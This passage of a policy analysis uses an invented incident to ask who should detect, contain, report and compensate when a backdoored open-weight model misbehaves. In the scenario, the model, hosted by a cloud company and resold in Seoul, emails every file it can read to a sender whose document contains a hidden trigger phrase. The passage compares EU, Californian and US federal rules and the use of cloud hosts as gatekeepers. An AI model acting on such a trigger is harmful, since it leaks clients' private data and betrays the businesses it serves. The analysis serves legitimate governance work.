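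- **The reseller**, in Seoul, pays the cloud company 1 billion won (about $700,000) a year. It sells access to 300 Korean businesses, along with its own software that lets the model read files and send email.

The model has a hidden flaw. If a document contains a certain harmless-looking phrase, the model emails every file it can read to the document's sender. Nobody knows whether someone planted this behaviour or the model picked it up by accident in training.

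On a Monday, an insurance broker in Busan discovers that its AI assistant has sent thousands of clients' claim files to a stranger. The broker tells the reseller, which tells the cloud company on Tuesday. On Thursday the cloud company confirms that the fault is in the model, but it keeps the service running until the following Monday so that customers can prepare a replacement. By then six businesses have each lost 1 billion won, four of them before Thursday and two afterwards.

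The table shows the position under present law.

| Step | Who knows | Who can act | Who must act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | The broker, then the reseller | The cloud company, or anyone else who downloads the weights and tests them | Nobody, unless a contract requires it |
| Notice | The reseller knows the 300 businesses; the cloud company knows the reseller and its other customers | Each company can warn its own customers | The broker must tell its clients and the Korean privacy regulator |
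| Containment | The cloud company, from Thursday | The cloud company can stop the service, and the reseller can stop the model sending email | The developer, if the European Commission requires it to withdraw the model |
| Official reports | The cloud company has the best evidence | Any of them can report voluntarily | The developer, if the theft is a "serious incident" under the AI Act |
| Compensation | Each business knows its own loss | The reseller and the cloud company have money within reach | Whoever broke a contract or was careless |

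### Finding the fault and limiting the damage

The broker would probably first suspect an employee or a stolen password. The reseller can reproduce the failure with the same document, but it cannot tell whether the cause is its own software, the cloud company's settings or the model. The cloud company can find out by giving the document to a bare copy of the weights and then to a different model. If only the bare copy sends the files, the fault is in the weights.

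Because the weights are open, the cloud company can run this test without the developer's help, but it needs the document. If it keeps no prompts for open-weight models, it must get a copy from the reseller or the broker.

The reseller can contain the problem fastest. Perhaps within an hour, it can make its software require a person's approval before sending email, and leave the model running for other work. A filter that blocks the phrase would be less reliable, because a slightly different phrase might have the same effect.

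Warning other users is harder. Other hosts serve the same model, and an unknown number of businesses run their own copies. A public warning that included the phrase would help all of them test their systems, but it would show criminals how to exploit the flaw. The cloud company could warn the developer and the other large hosts privately first and publish a few days later. That would protect most of the hosts' customers but leave businesses with their own copies exposed for longer.

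### Who must report

Three provisions require AI companies to report incidents, and none reaches a company that only hosts a model.

| Law | Who reports | To whom | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | The provider of a general-purpose model with systemic risk | The AI Office and, as appropriate, national authorities | "Without undue delay" |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | The provider of a high-risk system | The national market surveillance authority | 15 days at most; 10 after a death; 2 for a widespread infringement or serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure |
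| California's SB 53 | A developer that trained a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP | The state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days; if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, 24 hours to an appropriate authority |

The EU's code of practice adds fixed reporting deadlines to Article 55 for developers that sign the code. They must send a first report within 2 days of learning that their model was involved in a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 days for a death, and 15 days for other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment.

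The Hangzhou developer is subject to Article 55 because it trained its model with more than 10²⁵ FLOP and made the weights available in the EU. It must report the theft if it counts as a serious incident, which the Act defines to include breaches of EU rules protecting fundamental rights such as data protection. The theft is less certain to qualify because the victims are in South Korea, although the same flaw threatens European users. If the cloud company had found the flaw before anyone exploited it, there would have been no incident to report.

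Article 73 does not apply, because the reseller sells its software only in South Korea. The article's duties will also matter in practice only when the high-risk rules start, from December 2027. A German insurer that built a tool on the same model to price health insurance could then have to report an incident. The host would have to help only as far as its written agreement with the insurer required.

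SB 53 does not apply either, because the model is below the threshold. The law probably would not cover this incident even if the model were larger. It covers tampering with weights, stealing them, or losing control of a model, when this causes death or injury. It also covers catastrophic harm, meaning more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from one incident, and models that deceive their developers in ways that increase the risk of such harm. A host can still report voluntarily, because the California office also accepts reports from the public.

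Privacy law applies more directly to the host. Under the GDPR, a company that processes personal data for a customer must tell that customer without undue delay when it learns of a breach. This duty can apply to the German subsidiary even though the people affected live in South Korea. Under South Korean law, the broker must then notify its clients and the regulator within 72 hours of learning of the leak.

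The cloud company could argue that the breach happened in the reseller's software, which sent the emails, and that the Frankfurt servers worked normally. If that argument succeeds, the cloud company has no legal duty to tell any authority, even though it was the first to establish that the model is dangerous. The developer does have that duty but may not know about the danger.

### Leaving the duties with the developer

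Under the first rule, the developer tests the model, reports incidents, corrects the weights and pays for the harm. The EU's model rules and SB 53 mostly divide the work this way. Only the developer can search the training data for the phrase, and one correction by the developer could help every host.

*On Regulating Downstream AI Developers*, by Williams and colleagues, supports a version of this order for companies that adapt other developers' models. In Ansari's summary, the paper argues that governments should try voluntary guidance and duties on the original developer before regulating those companies directly. Such companies are numerous and varied, so supervising each of them would be expensive, and the same is true of small hosts and resellers.

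In the invented incident, a cooperative developer would find the cause, publish corrected weights and pay the six businesses 6 billion won. If the developer ignores everyone, the businesses receive nothing unless a Chinese court helps them collect. Under this rule, a delay costs the cloud company nothing, so it has little reason to hurry.

Duties that depend on training compute can also miss dangerous models, because a model can become more capable if its operator lets it reason for longer or choose the best of many attempts. Ansari, citing Pistillo and Villalobos, gives the example of an ability that would normally take 10²⁶ FLOP of training but might need only 10²⁴ with enough compute at the time of use. A model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP would be a factor of ten below the EU's threshold for systemic risk.

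If customers leave the cloud and run downloaded weights, the developer's duties stay the same. But every user then has to learn about the correction and install it, and some never will.

### Each company answers for what it controls

The second rule assigns each duty to the company that can perform it. The developer is responsible for the hidden behaviour, the cloud company for running the tests it reasonably could and quickly stopping a service it knows is faulty, and the reseller for letting the model send email without approval. No company is held responsible for a mistake it could not have prevented, and each has a reason to improve its own part.

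Ansari's analysis fits this approach because it separates the developer, the company that deploys the model, the user, and anyone who fine-tunes the model or builds software around it. Each can cause or prevent different failures. Williams and colleagues also accept that direct rules for companies that modify a model may be justified when those companies can raise its risk to an unacceptable level. Under such rules, the company that removed the model's refusals would be responsible for the result.

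A court applying this rule might assign the first four losses to the developer and the last two to the cloud company, which knew of the fault and kept selling. The six businesses would then collect 2 billion won of their 6 billion. The rule would also have to stop the cloud company from passing its share to the reseller through a contractual indemnity, or the reseller would pay for a delay it did not cause.

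The largest share would still fall on the company that nobody can reach. The businesses might also spend years establishing which company's part failed, and a small insurance broker cannot afford to investigate three companies on two continents. The cloud company would blame the reseller's email permissions, and the reseller would reply that the permissions were harmless until the model misbehaved.

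Another danger is that, if the law measures control by what a company actually does, a host that neither tests models nor keeps logs would bear less responsibility than a careful one. The law should instead measure control by what a host of that size could reasonably have done. For a large cloud company, that would include testing the model with hidden instructions and acting on a credible warning within a day or two.

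A business that downloads the weights takes over most of the control and therefore most of the responsibility. That may be reasonable for a bank with its own security team, but the Busan broker would mainly have lost the only wealthy company it could sue.

### The nearest seller pays first

The third rule extends importer liability from physical goods to AI services and to business losses. The injured business claims from the nearest seller that its courts can reach, and that seller recovers what it can from the companies further up the supply chain. The broker deals with a company it knows, in its own language, and does not have to prove which part of the chain failed. The seller can also use insurance to spread the cost over all its customers.

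If an incident like this one happened once in ten years, the expected cost would be 600 million won a year, or 2 million won (about $1,400) for each of 300 customers, before the insurer's own costs and profit. But a flaw in a popular model would affect every company that resells it at the same time, so an insurer that covered many of them could face all their claims in one week. It would probably charge much more or exclude such flaws.

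Suppose the reseller has no insurance and 2 billion won in assets. Its contract with the cloud company caps what it can recover at 1 billion won, and it can recover nothing from the developer. The six businesses share 3 billion won, so each recovers half its loss, and the reseller goes bankrupt. In this example, the reseller is the smallest company in the chain and knows the least about the model, although as the nearest seller it may be the easiest to sue.

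It would help if the law stopped contracts from capping a seller's claim against its supplier, and let injured customers claim from the next reachable company when the first cannot pay. The cloud company would then cover the missing 3 billion won, and would have a strong reason to test the model or demand insurance from the developer before selling it.

The third rule would have done little for the Korean bank customers. They had bought nothing from the company that supplied DeepSeek's model, and the attacker caused the harm rather than a fault in the model. A seller's strict liability for defects does not easily cover crimes committed with a product that works.

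The rule could also push businesses towards downloads. If insurance makes the hosted service more expensive, some customers will run the free weights themselves. They will save money but have no seller to turn to if something goes wrong.

### Large hosts as gatekeepers

The fourth rule would make large hosts regulated gatekeepers. They would have to test models before offering them, keep logs, check customers' identities and act against misuse. In the 2024 paper *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim and colleagues argue that companies that provide computing power can serve as intermediaries for AI regulation by securing AI systems, keeping records, verifying what customers are doing and enforcing the rules.

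The case for this is partly practical. Ramzanali points out that Amazon, Microsoft and Google run about six in ten of the world's AI data centres, so a regulator could cover much of the market by supervising a few companies. His proposals for the American cloud market include checking customers' identities and designating the cloud as critical infrastructure, partly because cloud failures have grounded flights and interrupted government services. Ansari finds that fifteen of twenty controls already have a commercial technical basis, which suggests that large hosts could begin soon.

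In the invented incident, testing before sale would probably have missed the flaw, because nobody knew the phrase. Logs would have been more useful, because after Tuesday's complaint the cloud company could have searched recent traffic for other models that suddenly emailed files to strangers, and warned those customers. If the company had also had a duty to stop serving a model once it had confirmed a serious fault, the last two losses, worth 2 billion won, would have been prevented. The first four businesses would still need compensation, which gatekeeping alone does not require anyone to pay.

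Identity checks would matter more in a case like the bank breaches. Heim and Egan have proposed such checks for customers that rent computing power to develop advanced AI. Ansari accepts that the checks can extend to the use of models but warns that they are harder to apply there. A company that trains a large model is a big customer with a long contract, while a host constantly receives small requests, many of them sent by software. The host can easily check a reseller once, but it must then rely on the reseller to know who sent each request.

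The figure of fifteen out of twenty also overstates how complete the controls are, because Ansari counts a control as ready if a large provider already uses the underlying technology, even when nobody has shown that the control would satisfy a regulator or resist a determined opponent. The ratings are mostly one person's judgement. A second rater checked seven of them, agreed on five and was one step more cautious on the other two.

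More importantly, the ratings hold only if the host cooperates and the user has no more than moderate skill and resources. A dishonest host could lie about which model it runs or tamper with the evidence that it follows the rules. No control in Ansari's study is adequate against a host with a government's resources. Fine-tuning also defeats the controls inside a model. In the bank breaches, the attacker probably used a reseller that no American gatekeeper rule would have covered.

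Gatekeeping would also give more power to companies that may already have too much. The large cloud companies supply, invest in and compete with AI developers. Amazon could test Qwen more strictly or more slowly than its own models. Ramzanali's other proposals therefore matter here. He would require cloud companies to treat customers neutrally, separate parts of their businesses, make it easier to move data between clouds, and restrict ownership by foreign adversaries. A gatekeeper rule without the neutrality requirement could reduce competition more than it improved safety.

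The most serious weakness is that customers can download the model. Ansari cites Alexander, who argues that capable open-weight models make control through a few computing providers partly obsolete. Ansari also cites Gomes, who expects restrictions on access to shift the risk elsewhere unless governments also control the hardware. If 30 of the reseller's 300 customers downloaded the model to avoid identity checks, the cloud company could no longer warn them or switch off their copies.

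Some of them would still rent computers from a cloud company to run the weights. Heim and colleagues argue that a provider can often tell from ordinary usage data whether a customer is training a model or running one, without reading the customer's content. That could help find a large unauthorised service, but it would not reveal that a broker's assistant was emailing files to a stranger. Closer monitoring might, but it would also let the cloud company read the data its customers had moved to a private machine to protect.

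### What the federal bills would adopt

The three main federal AI bills of late 2026 mostly follow the first rule. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up tests for advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None had become law by 4 December.

| Bill | Main requirement | Effect on the Hangzhou developer |
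|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Independent organisations evaluate models, but there are no binding federal safety standards | It could refuse to take part |
| MONITOR Act | The government must approve an advanced model before release | It could publish the weights from China without approval |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Government evaluators work inside AI companies, and developers are liable for unintended actions against third parties | Evaluators could not enter without China's consent, and damages would be hard to collect |

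The original FRONTIER Act, from July, also concentrated on developers. It scaled their duties, including audits and incident reports, to their size, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The SAFE AI Act's liability rule seems to fit the clients whose files the model sent to a stranger, since they are third parties. It fits the broker less well, because the broker chose to use the model.

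Hashim and colleagues mention no separate duties for hosts in any of the three bills, but the power to block a model could still affect hosts, depending on its wording. If an order bound only the developer, the American cloud company could keep serving the flawed model from Frankfurt. If it bound anyone who offered the model commercially, the cloud company would have to stop, and the government would be using it to enforce the block without having required it to test anything or keep logs. Under the SAFE AI Act, the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately, while most of the other measures would take 18 months to start.

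Another proposal, a bipartisan bill sponsored by Representative Ted Lieu, focuses on containment. It would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down an AI model in certain emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). For a foreign open-weight model, such an order would help only if the department could send it to the hosts that run the model.

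The AI LEAD Act comes closest to the third rule, because a company that deploys a model may have to pay in place of a developer the court cannot reach. No major federal bill combines that liability with a duty on large hosts to report serious flaws. A short amendment could add that duty. Any company that sells access to a model and confirms a serious flaw in it would have to tell the new regulator, the developer and its own customers within a fixed time.
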